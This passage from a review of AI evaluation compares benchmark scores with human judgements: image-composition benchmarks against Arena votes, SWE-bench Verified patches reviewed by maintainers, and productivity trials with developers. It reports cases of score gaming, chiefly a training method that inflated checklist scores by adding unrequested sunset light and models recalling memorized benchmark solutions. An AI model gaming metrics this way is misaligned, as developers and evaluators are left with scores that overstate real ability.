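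Most of that difference arises because errors on individual atoms compound. If a model draws each atom correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets three atoms right together 73% of the time (0.9³) and ten atoms 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The same calculation with Qwen-Image's 85.3%, averaged over the eight prompt lengths, gives 38%, which is close to what people found. For the longest prompts, however, it predicts 20%, while the newer models almost never succeed. A prompt with ten atoms has to include numbers and relations, which models get wrong most often. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. *Easier Painting than Thinking* (Li et al., 2026) tested 38 models with about 13,500 checklist questions and also found that they still perform poorly on highly compositional prompts.

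#### Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2 comes with an automatic checker called Soft-TIFA. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at the picture and answers one question about each atom. Soft-TIFA doesn't record a plain right or wrong. It takes the probability p that the vision-language model assigns to the correct answer. The ordinary average of these probabilities estimates how many atoms are right. For the prompt as a whole, Kamath and colleagues use the geometric mean,

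(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

which a single very low probability pulls down.

The method was tested using AUROC, which measures how often a picture that people marked as fully correct scores higher than one they marked as wrong. Guessing would give 50%. The geometric mean reached 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which asks the same vision-language model one question about the entire prompt, and 91.6% for TIFA, an older checklist method.

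AUROC measures only whether the scores rank pictures correctly, so scores can have a high AUROC and still be too high. If nine atoms have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.05, the picture is almost certainly wrong, but its geometric mean is 0.73. Across the whole benchmark, Gemini scores 44.6 on the original prompts, although people found only 31.0% of its pictures fully correct. Soft-TIFA therefore overrates the best models, whereas the old detector underrated them.

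Scores also depend on which judge model answers the questions. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of Qwen-Image on 400 of the prompts. It scored 33.9 with the official judge and 50.4 with a judge from another model family. Prompt-level scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same judge.

A vision-language model can go out of date, as a detector can. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen's vision-language models as judges. With VQAScore, each judge agreed well with people about image models older than itself, but less and less about newer ones. Soft-TIFA showed a smaller decline, possibly because a question about one atom depends less on the overall look of the picture. Kamath and colleagues expect Soft-TIFA could still drift over a longer period.

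#### What a gain in atoms is worth

The multiplication also means that the same gain in atom score raises the prompt score more for a model that already gets most atoms right. Li and colleagues trained the newer Qwen-Image with a critic, a vision-language model that identifies errors in a picture and suggests fixes. The atom score rose by 6 points, from 78.3 to 84.2, and the prompt score by 17, from 31.8 to 49.0. In *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the much weaker SDXL on pictures and captions that differ in one detail. According to Wizwand's *Text-to-Image Generation on GenEval 2 (test)*, a listing of published results, SDXL's atom score rose by nearly 7 points, from 50.1 to 56.7, but its prompt score rose only from 9.1 to 10.9. If atoms were independent, we would expect the prompt score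 to rise by about 12 points for Qwen-Image and 2 for SDXL. Reporting only atom scores would make the two improvements look alike, but someone who needs the whole prompt right would hardly notice SDXL's.

Even a correct prompt score leaves out anything the prompt doesn't mention. In one experiment, Li and colleagues told the critic to add warm sunset light to every scene it suggested. One of the rival training methods they tested then put sunset light into more than 80% of its pictures, whatever the prompt. Its prompt score still rose from 31.8 to 37.6, because the checklist has no questions about unrequested lighting. Their own method avoided this problem, but its 17-point gain with an ordinary critic barely changed the score from PickScore, the preference model, which rose from 23.86 to 23.99.

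### Composition and arena votes

Arena also ranks image models, using the same kind of blind vote between two pictures. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, calls such rankings the gold standard for comparing models overall.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (July 2026), a paper on an open image model, compares the Arena ratings of six models with their scores on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, a benchmark with longer prompts, and reports clear reversals of rank. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had the highest Arena rating of the six but ranked in the middle on both benchmarks. The developers also found a reversal between two versions of their own model. The version they considered stronger, and released, scored 0.85 on GenEval, while a variant that used a different image-compression component, SANA-VAE, scored 0.92.

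Six models is a small sample, and these developers have an interest in the result because several rivals beat their released model on GenEval. GPT-Image-2's middling rank also depends on which models they chose. In the same report's longer tables, it ranks second of 14 on GenEval and 13th of 17 on DPG-Bench. Thirteen of the 14 GenEval scores lie between 0.82 and 0.90. The errors in the audit differed between models by more than that range, so the order within it means little.

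This makes it hard to learn anything about people's preferences from a reversal on GenEval. In the same table, FLUX.2-dev, an open model, beats Google's Nano Banana 2 by 0.87 to 0.83. But *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu et al., 2026) lists Arena scores on which Nano Banana 2 leads by 128 points, enough to win about two thirds of decided votes. Voters may care about things other than composition, or Nano Banana 2 may compose better than its GenEval score suggests, since the detector marked the original Nano Banana 17.7 points too low. GPT-Image-2's results give some support to the second explanation, since it ranks first of 18 models both for following the prompt and overall on Qwen-Image-Bench, a newer benchmark that *Boogu-Image-0.1* also reports.

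The Boogu developers used GenEval to choose among text encoders, the part of the model that reads the prompt. They tried three sizes in a small, partly trained model, and the score rose with encoder size, from 0.60 to 0.65. This is a more reasonable use of the benchmark because the scores are far below the maximum and the pictures all come from the same kind of model.

#### Harder prompts

A better test of whether composition tracks preference needs prompts that still distinguish between good models. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) has 801 prompts with strict requirements, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass whose needle points at the setting sun. To count dice, its program has a vision-language model draw a box around each one and check the boxes, then uses ordinary code to do the sums. On 117 questions of this kind, this method raised agreement with people from 68.4%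 to 91.5%. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement on only 23.9% of the prompts.

Hu and colleagues report a strong correlation between their scores and the ratings on three voting sites. Their models range from small open ones to the best commercial systems, so almost any sensible measure would rank the weak models below the strong ones. The match is poor among the top models. In the Arena scores from September 2026, Nano Banana 2 is just ahead of Seedream 5.0 Pro, and Nano Banana Pro is third. GenOlympiad's more lenient score, which gives partial credit, ranks these three in the reverse order.

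Hu and colleagues' choice of prompts may have contributed to this. They kept prompts that five models had trouble with, which they say may lower those models' scores. Of the three models compared here, only Nano Banana 2 was among those five.

The tests also included language models built for programming, which write a web page that draws the picture with code. GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on 40.5% of the prompts, far more than any image model, but scored 4.61 out of 10 for appearance, compared with 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro and 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. This is limited evidence that a model can be better at the checkable skill and worse overall, because the ratings came from GPT-4.1, not from people. Seedream 5.0 Pro, a leading image model, also got almost the same appearance rating as the programming models (4.62). Many of the prompts also test reasoning more than drawing. When GPT-5.6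 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, its strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 with no change to the image model.

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose 310 difficult prompts that people had typed into Arena, averaging about 430 words, and split each into around 30 yes-or-no questions. They compared 11 models' scores on these questions with their Arena ratings, and concluded that Arena rank is a weak proxy for how well a model follows the prompt. Recraft V4 was fourth of the 11 on the questions but 29th on Arena, below Hunyuan Image 3.0, which was tenth on the questions and 15th on Arena.

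Calling the relationship "weak" may overstate the case, since their figures give a rank correlation of about 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. DPG-Bench has a similar correlation on the same models, at 0.67. With only 11 models, though, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and much of the 0.65 comes from three models that lead both lists. Among the other eight, the correlation is only about 0.1. A large difference in composition scores probably indicates which of two models people will prefer, but a small one is little help in predicting preferences between models of similar standing.

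#### What the votes reward

Some of the mismatch comes from the votes. Ban, Hsu and colleagues, most of whom work at Arena, write that pairwise votes reveal little about details such as whether every requested object is present. Votes can also reflect things unrelated to the prompt. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people tend to judge the picture with the more attractive face as better. In 10,000 simulated rankings based on those choices, ratings rose with attractiveness. *Visual Generation in the New Era* adds that the mix of prompts visitors submit can hide a model's weaknesses.

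The way an automatic judge scores pictures can also affect how closely a benchmark matches human ratings. *GenArena* (2026) ranked image-editing models in two ways and compared each ranking with the models' order on Arena. The rank correlation was 0.36 when GPT-4.1 scored each picture by itself, and 0.86 when a small Qwen model compared pictures in pairs. The two methods used different judges, so the scoring format may not explain the entire difference. But a low correlation with Arena doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark tests the wrong skill.

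Training experiments suggest that training a model only for composition or only for appeal can make the other worse. When Ban, Xie and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only on HPSv3, a preference model, its HPSv3 score rose by 33% but its score for following the prompt fell by about 14%. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev only on a checklist of what the prompt asked for. With Gemini as the judge, the trained model won just 36.6% of comparisons with the original. Training that combined the checklist with a preference model and further safeguards raised the model's rating in live Arena votes from 1133 to 1202.

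## Test-passing code reviewed by project maintainers

Arena votes show which of two pictures people prefer, but not whether either is good enough to use. Open-source maintainers make that decision about each proposed change to their software, and they usually give reasons. METR asked some of them to review patches that had already passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, for years the most cited coding benchmark.

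### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported on GitHub and a developer later fixed. The AI agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and edits the code to solve the problem.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the benchmark is scored. Some tests fail on the old code and pass with the developer's fix, so they check that the patch solves the problem. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent can't see any of the tests. A task is solved only if the agent's patch passes all of them, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

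The 500 tasks came from a screening of 1,699 tasks in the original SWE-bench. Three software developers checked each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The most common complaint, raised for 61.1% of the tasks, was that the tests might reject valid solutions.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the remaining tasks in August 2024. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026.

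### METR's review

For its study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). Their projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests reject good work.

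The reviews took place on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the problem arose. The projects' usual automatic checks could not run there, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This made the reviews more lenient toward the AI patches than real reviews would be.

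METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. Some may have guessed, since AI code has recognisable patterns and the human patches were already part of their projects. The maintainers also saw several different solutions to the same problem, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

The 47 human patches, of which the maintainers accepted about 68%, serve as the baseline. On average the maintainers rated these patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the refusals probably came down to a final detail or to taste. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

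adjusted acceptance = share accepted / 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjustment assumes that every rejection of a human patch was noise, and that noise led maintainers to reject the same proportion of acceptable AI patches. It doesn't account for maintainers accepting patches they should have rejected. If that happened often, the adjusted rates are too high.

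### The size of the gap

Across the five models, the test score was on average 24.2 points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. That unadjusted gap and the number of passing patches imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 21%. The maintainers accepted a little under two in five of the AI patches that passed, compared with about two in three of the human patches. This is the basis for METR's summary that roughly half of the passing patches would not get merged, even after allowing for noise.

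The baseline comes from 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 18 points at 55% and about 30 points at 81%, so there would still be a gap in either case.

METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so minor objections from maintainers don't explain the gap.

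The gap also appears in the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model completes successfully half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant getting the maintainers' approval. METR is more confident that the difference is large than it is in the exact numbers, because the tasks vary too little in length to estimate them precisely.

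The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell how much of this variation comes from the projects' standards rather than the individual reviewers'.

### Why maintainers refused

The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch: it didn't fix the reported problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was too low. Poor quality could mean wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The tests should have caught the first two problems, but they weren't designed to measure code quality.

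| Model | Tasks with a passing patch, of 95 | Change in the maintainers' verdicts from the model above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more patches accepted, but also more refused for not fixing the problem |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | Hardly any more accepted; more refused only for code quality |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | Mainly better code quality |

GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks, about as many as the two newest Claude models, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker.

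From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the pass rate p rose from 54% to 63%, while METR describes the rise in acceptance A as minimal. Since A = p·a, where a is the share of passing patches that maintainers accept, a must have fallen to about 85% of its earlier value if A did not change at all. With the next model, p rose by only 3 points, and most of the improvement was in the quality of the code. Both comparisons involve small numbers of patches, so neither should carry much weight alone.

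METR's breakdown suggests that a fell because Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on harder tasks, not because it wrote sloppier code throughout. Patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them but failed on quality.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) examined this more directly by comparing older and newer models only on tasks that both had solved. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 of 300 tasks in an easier version of SWE-bench, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. On the 71 tasks that both solved, two programs that scan code for likely faults and poor structure found no significant difference. A pair of DeepSeek models gave the same result on 56 tasks. These comparisons show no sign that newer models write sloppier or tidier code. But one of the scanners reported no difference for most pairs of patches, and a tool that rarely reacts to a 17-line change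 can detect little of what a maintainer would object to.

### Whether the gap is growing

The size of the gap is well established, but whether it is growing is not. METR fitted a straight line to the five models' scores by release date. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). Without the adjustment, the difference was 15.5 points a year (standard error 4.6).

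Based on these two figures, the test score rose by about 28 points a year, the patch acceptance rate by about 12 or 13, and the adjusted acceptance rate by about 18. Across these models, a 10-point gain on the tests came with a gain of roughly 4 to 5 points in the acceptance rate, or 6 to 7 after the adjustment.

The slower rise in maintainer acceptance is weak evidence that its gap with the test score is widening. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference in growth shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with acceptance catching up. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

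Even if the gap is really widening, passing patches may not be getting worse. If maintainers always accepted the same share of passing patches, the gap in points would still grow as more patches passed. At the average adjusted acceptance rate of about 55%, a rise of 28 points a year on the tests would widen the gap by 12 or 13 points a year. METR's estimate of the widening is slightly lower.

### The earlier study of 18 tasks

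METR's August 2025 study, the source of the string-slicing patch, used 18 longer tasks, which had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. Fifteen came from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, another large project. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points.

METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches for five types of failure. None was ready to merge, and every patch had at least three of the five.

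| Type of failure | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only four patches passed, so 25% of them is a single patch. Still, the two columns look similar apart from the core function. The agent documented and tested its solution about as often when it had solved the problem as when it hadn't.

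METR estimated that the passing patches would need 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent, so a rejected patch can still save time. The acceptance rate was zero partly because every part of a patch had to be right. The projects also have unusually high standards. Many private codebases don't require full documentation for each function and might have accepted the same patches unchanged.

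### One attempt and no feedback

METR rejects the strong reading of these studies, that AI agents can't write code that maintainers want. The agents had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their patches after feedback. The human patches in the baseline had already been through such revision. METR thinks better prompting and tooling could probably fix many of the remaining problems, including those of code quality and project standards.

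The objection about feedback is convincing, but some later evidence goes against the one about prompting. Kadam tested ten ways of improving AI code on four models. Asking for good quality in a single attempt increased the number of issues that a scanning program found and hardly changed the scores from AI judges. When the models instead revised their code in response to the scanner's findings, the number of issues fell, but an AI judge rated the code lower for every model. However, Kadam used benchmark problems and no maintainers, and a general request for quality is a poor substitute for telling an agent how a particular project's maintainers want things done.

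In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents specific requirements that maintainers had set in real reviews, such as keeping an interface compatible with older code. They built 303 repair tasks around these requirements. In one task, the agent has to make a program raise an error for a data type it can't handle, and the reviewer requires the error message to name the type. Separate sets of tests check the repair and the requirement.

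Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the first set, and 221 of these (34%) broke the requirement despite clear instructions. He and colleagues chose requirements that a working repair can easily violate, and left out requests about naming, formatting and documentation, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often maintainers would refuse a repair.

### Tests that reject good patches

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject any code that fails the tests. But OpenAI's February 2026 audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, found that the tests reject a good deal of valid work despite the screening.

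The auditors had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests require specific details that a working solution doesn't need. For example, one task for pylint, a program that checks Python code, concerns diagrams that ignore type hints. Its tests import the function `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

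In another 18.8%, the tests check for things that the description leaves out. For example, a developer on the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are bound to be more common. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed now looks too low.

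These flaws make it hard to trust the highest scores as measures of skill. A system that passes 97% of the tasks fails only 15, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's auditors called extremely difficult or impossible. It may pass some of those by luckily guessing a function's name, but memorization is a more likely explanation for many. The tasks and their solutions are public, and OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem for some of them. On one task, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter called `edit_only` from a later version of the software. The tests require that parameter, but it isn't in the task description. Gains from memorization raise the score but wouldn't help a maintainer with a new problem.

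#### Errors in the other direction

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 longer tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that about 30% of those tasks are also broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some of the tests are again too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asks for one space where the hidden test requires two. Other tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. Engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI's AI agents, doing the same job, found it in 4.1%.

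Adding tests can catch more wrong solutions but also reject more correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a programming problem for which extra, automatically written tests cut the share of wrong solutions that passed from 20% to 3%, but also cut the share of correct solutions that passed from 100% to 81%.

#### What strict tests do to METR's result

If the tests reject good patches, METR has undercounted what maintainers would accept. In a small check, METR found wrongly rejected patches for 1 of 27 problems, and correcting for this hardly changed the results. With so few cases, however, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The models failed the tests on about 44% of tasks, so at that rate their acceptance would rise by another 8 points, or 12 after the adjustment, and the average gap would fall from 24 points to roughly 12.

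That is close to a worst case, because a patch wrongly rejected by overly strict tests must still meet a maintainer's standards for code quality, and many of the patches that passed the tests did not.

Maintainers also make mistakes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 fixes by coding agents that maintainers had merged to make software faster. Nine produced no significant speedup or made the software slower. Reviewers can quickly spot clumsy code but can't see how long it takes to run, so an automatic measurement would have been more reliable here.

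### Newer models

The newest model in METR's blinded review dates from September 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with models released in 2026. For several benchmarks, experienced developers instead write down in advance what they would reject.

The best documented example is FrontierCode, from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any of a task's *blockers*, the criteria it must meet to be merged. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets. Tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability.

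One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. If someone later changes where the function sends its text, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place. The maintainer had decided that this flaw should block the code from being merged. No ordinary test of the program's behaviour would catch it, because the result on the screen is identical.

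In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the October version with larger tasks and stricter criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Eight models that scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1, from 43.9% to 54.6%, now span 28 points. The gap between Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 7 points to 17. Models that score similarly on an easier test can evidently differ a good deal in how much else they get right, although the larger tasks may account for some of the spread.

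*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports higher scores, 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.7% for GPT-6 Astra, on 100 tasks that also have blockers. These scores include partial credit, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five attempts. The typical reference solution changes 471 lines, while the human patches in METR's sample changed about 17.

Current models are therefore attempting far harder work than METR's maintainers saw, and they still often fall short of criteria that developers wrote with merging in mind. But none of these scores is an acceptance rate, because no maintainer reads the new patches. The written criteria cover more than a test suite does, but developers can train models against them in the same way, so it is again unclear whether people would accept the patches that pass.

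### Training on test results

These comparisons are all between finished models, so they can't show how training with tests as the reward changes a model's code. Nobody seems to have had maintainers review a model's patches from before and after such training.

Kadam found the same gap in the research in a review of 628 studies on the quality of AI code. Training may affect wordiness, since a known bias in GRPO makes answers longer, especially incorrect ones. But according to Kadam, nobody has directly studied this effect on code quality. Kadam also found that only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they set out to improve.

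The closest evidence concerns a related skill, writing tests. Tests were missing or inadequate in all four of the passing patches in METR's earlier study. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports several training runs that started from the same model. Rewarding only correct solutions raised the share of solved tasks from 35.2% to 39.6% but barely improved the agent's own tests, whose precision rose from 26.8% to 28.5%. Rewarding the tests as well raised the share of solved tasks to 43.0% and the precision of the tests to 41.7%.

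## Coding and research benchmarks compared with results at work

Maintainers' reviews of patches don't measure whether people get more done with a higher-scoring model or are happier with it. Even a patch that works can waste a developer's time if it takes too long to check.

### An experiment with seven models

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, tested this directly, although with models now long out of date. They gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. One group worked without a model. The rest each used one of seven models, which either suggested code as the programmers typed (autocomplete) or answered questions in a chat window. A task counted as complete once the code passed hidden tests.

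Six of the seven assistants were autocomplete and chat versions of GPT-3.5 and of two sizes of CodeLlama, an open programming model from Meta. The seventh was GPT-4o, in chat only. Mozannar and colleagues assigned participants to models at random, except for the GPT-4o group, which they ran later.

The 17 tasks included solving algorithmic problems from HumanEval (the benchmark OpenAI used to test Codex), rearranging data, and editing existing code. The models received a task's description only if the participant typed it in, because in real work the programmer's intention is often not written down.

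Programmers without a model took 400 seconds per task on average.

| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat answers people copied from | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Better models tended to save people more time, but not in proportion to their scores. In the chat versions, CodeLlama-34b scores 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and people using it finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scores 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster than CodeLlama-34b's. GPT-4o's users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5's. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, gains on benchmarks may be of little practical use.

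The experiment had only about 25 to 35 users per model, too few to show whether that is right. The 22.8% could plausibly be anything from 2.8% to 38.7%, and the 8.3% anything from an 11.2% slowdown to a 24.6% speedup, so the second step may have helped as much as the first. No model significantly changed how many tasks people completed, perhaps because 35 minutes is too short for the saved time to add up to another task.

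There is also a simple reason to expect diminishing returns. Suppose a model can take over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast, but the user spends extra time r (as a share of the original time) on writing prompts, waiting and checking. Then

new time / old time = (1 − s) + s/k + r

If s is 50%, k is 5 and r is 15%, the task takes 75% of its original time. Doubling the model's speed to k = 10 only reduces this to 70%. If slow checking raises r to 50%, the task takes 110% of its original time even with k = 5. A better model can also raise s or lower r, but a test score doesn't show by how much.

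The results also varied by type of task. People with a model took 26.3% less time to rearrange data and 17.1% less to edit code, but 11.4% more to solve the algorithmic problems. Mozannar and colleagues call these differences suggestive. If the differences are real, the models helped least on the kind of problem that HumanEval contains.

#### Whether people liked the suggestions that helped

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. CodeLlama-34b saved programmers about a minute per task, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful than the smaller CodeLlama, which saved them no time.

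This conclusion depends heavily on one pair of models. GPT-3.5 came first of the three in the table on every measure, and the difference in accepted suggestions between the two CodeLlamas (5% against 9%) could easily be due to chance. Still, the participants' comments help explain why they might have disliked a model that helped them. Of those who commented on CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete, 54% complained that its suggestions lacked context, for example that they were in the wrong programming language. In chat, the model took about 10 seconds to answer, twice as long as the others.

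Acceptance is also a crude measure of preference. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it formatted and then delete it, and they were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept one they had asked for. Mozannar and colleagues checked which accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later and found that CodeLlama-34b's remained more often than CodeLlama-7b's. Whether programmers keep a suggestion may therefore be a better measure of how much it helps them than whether they accept it.

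### Predicting preferences from more than one check

Copilot Arena collects programmers' choices between code suggestions on a larger scale. *SWE-IF* (2025), first released as *Vibe Checker*, notes that Copilot Arena's rankings correlate weakly or even negatively with models' scores on popular tests of whether code works. The paper calls a user's decision to keep or reject code the "vibe check". Users want code that works, but they also want it to read cleanly, avoid obvious bad habits and do what they meant.

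*SWE-IF* hypothesizes that benchmarks miss an important part of what people prefer because they check only whether code works. To address this, it proposes VeriCode, a catalogue of coding instructions that a program can verify. A model gets one score for working code and another for following instructions, so researchers can test whether the two scores together predict people's preferences better than the score for working code alone.

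A second check can add information only if models that do well on the first check sometimes fail the second, as they did with the maintainers' requirements in He and colleagues' experiment. Researchers also need to test any improvement in prediction on votes they didn't use to choose the weight of each score. On the votes used to fit those weights, the combination can't do worse than the test score alone, even if the second check is worthless.

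The right weight probably also depends on the user. Most of Mozannar and colleagues' participants were students working quickly through short exercises, and some wanted chat models to leave out explanations and give only code. Someone who has to maintain the code for years has more reason to care about documentation and conventions. Participants also complained about slow answers and suggestions that interrupted their thinking, problems that no check of the code can detect.

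### Experienced developers on their own projects

The best-known result on productivity comes from METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, on large open-source projects they knew well. They broke bigger jobs into tasks of an hour or two and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

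Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

METR's result doesn't contradict the time savings in the 2024 experiment. Participants in that experiment were mostly students working on small, unfamiliar problems. METR's developers already knew their code, so a model could save them less time and they could notice more that needed fixing. The trial shows that impressive benchmark scores didn't guarantee a speedup in early 2025. But because it compared AI with no AI, rather than a better model with a worse one, it can't show whether higher scores brought people closer to a speedup.

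#### The follow-up

The slowdown no longer fairly describes how AI affects such developers. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It covers more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
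| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning members of that group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR's estimate for the original group went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, mistakenly describes the estimate as essentially unchanged. METR wrote the second figure as −18%, meaning less time, and the reviewers may have read it as a slowdown.

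Both new intervals include zero, so the experiment alone doesn't prove a speedup. METR still thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that the true effect is probably larger than the one it measured. The reason is that developers had become less willing to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

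A trial can miss a large benefit from AI if developers choose which tasks to include. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time on a quarter of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then saves 12.5% of the total time. But if the developer withholds that quarter from the trial, the trial will measure no saving.

Other problems make the result harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people too. Developers who started an agent and then worked on something else found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers also reported that code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions, so tasks that took the same time may not have involved the same amount of work.

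METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the improvement. The data are even weaker evidence about benchmarks, because several things changed between the two experiments and any of them could explain part of the difference in results. The models improved, but the developers also gained experience, agents replaced simpler tools, and different people volunteered different tasks.

### What people report, and who reviews the code

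Because developers now resist working without AI, METR has started using surveys as well. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways about the value of their work, and the median answers were only between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI.

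AI can increase the speed of work more than its value because it changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but the dashboard adds little value if the project hardly needed one.

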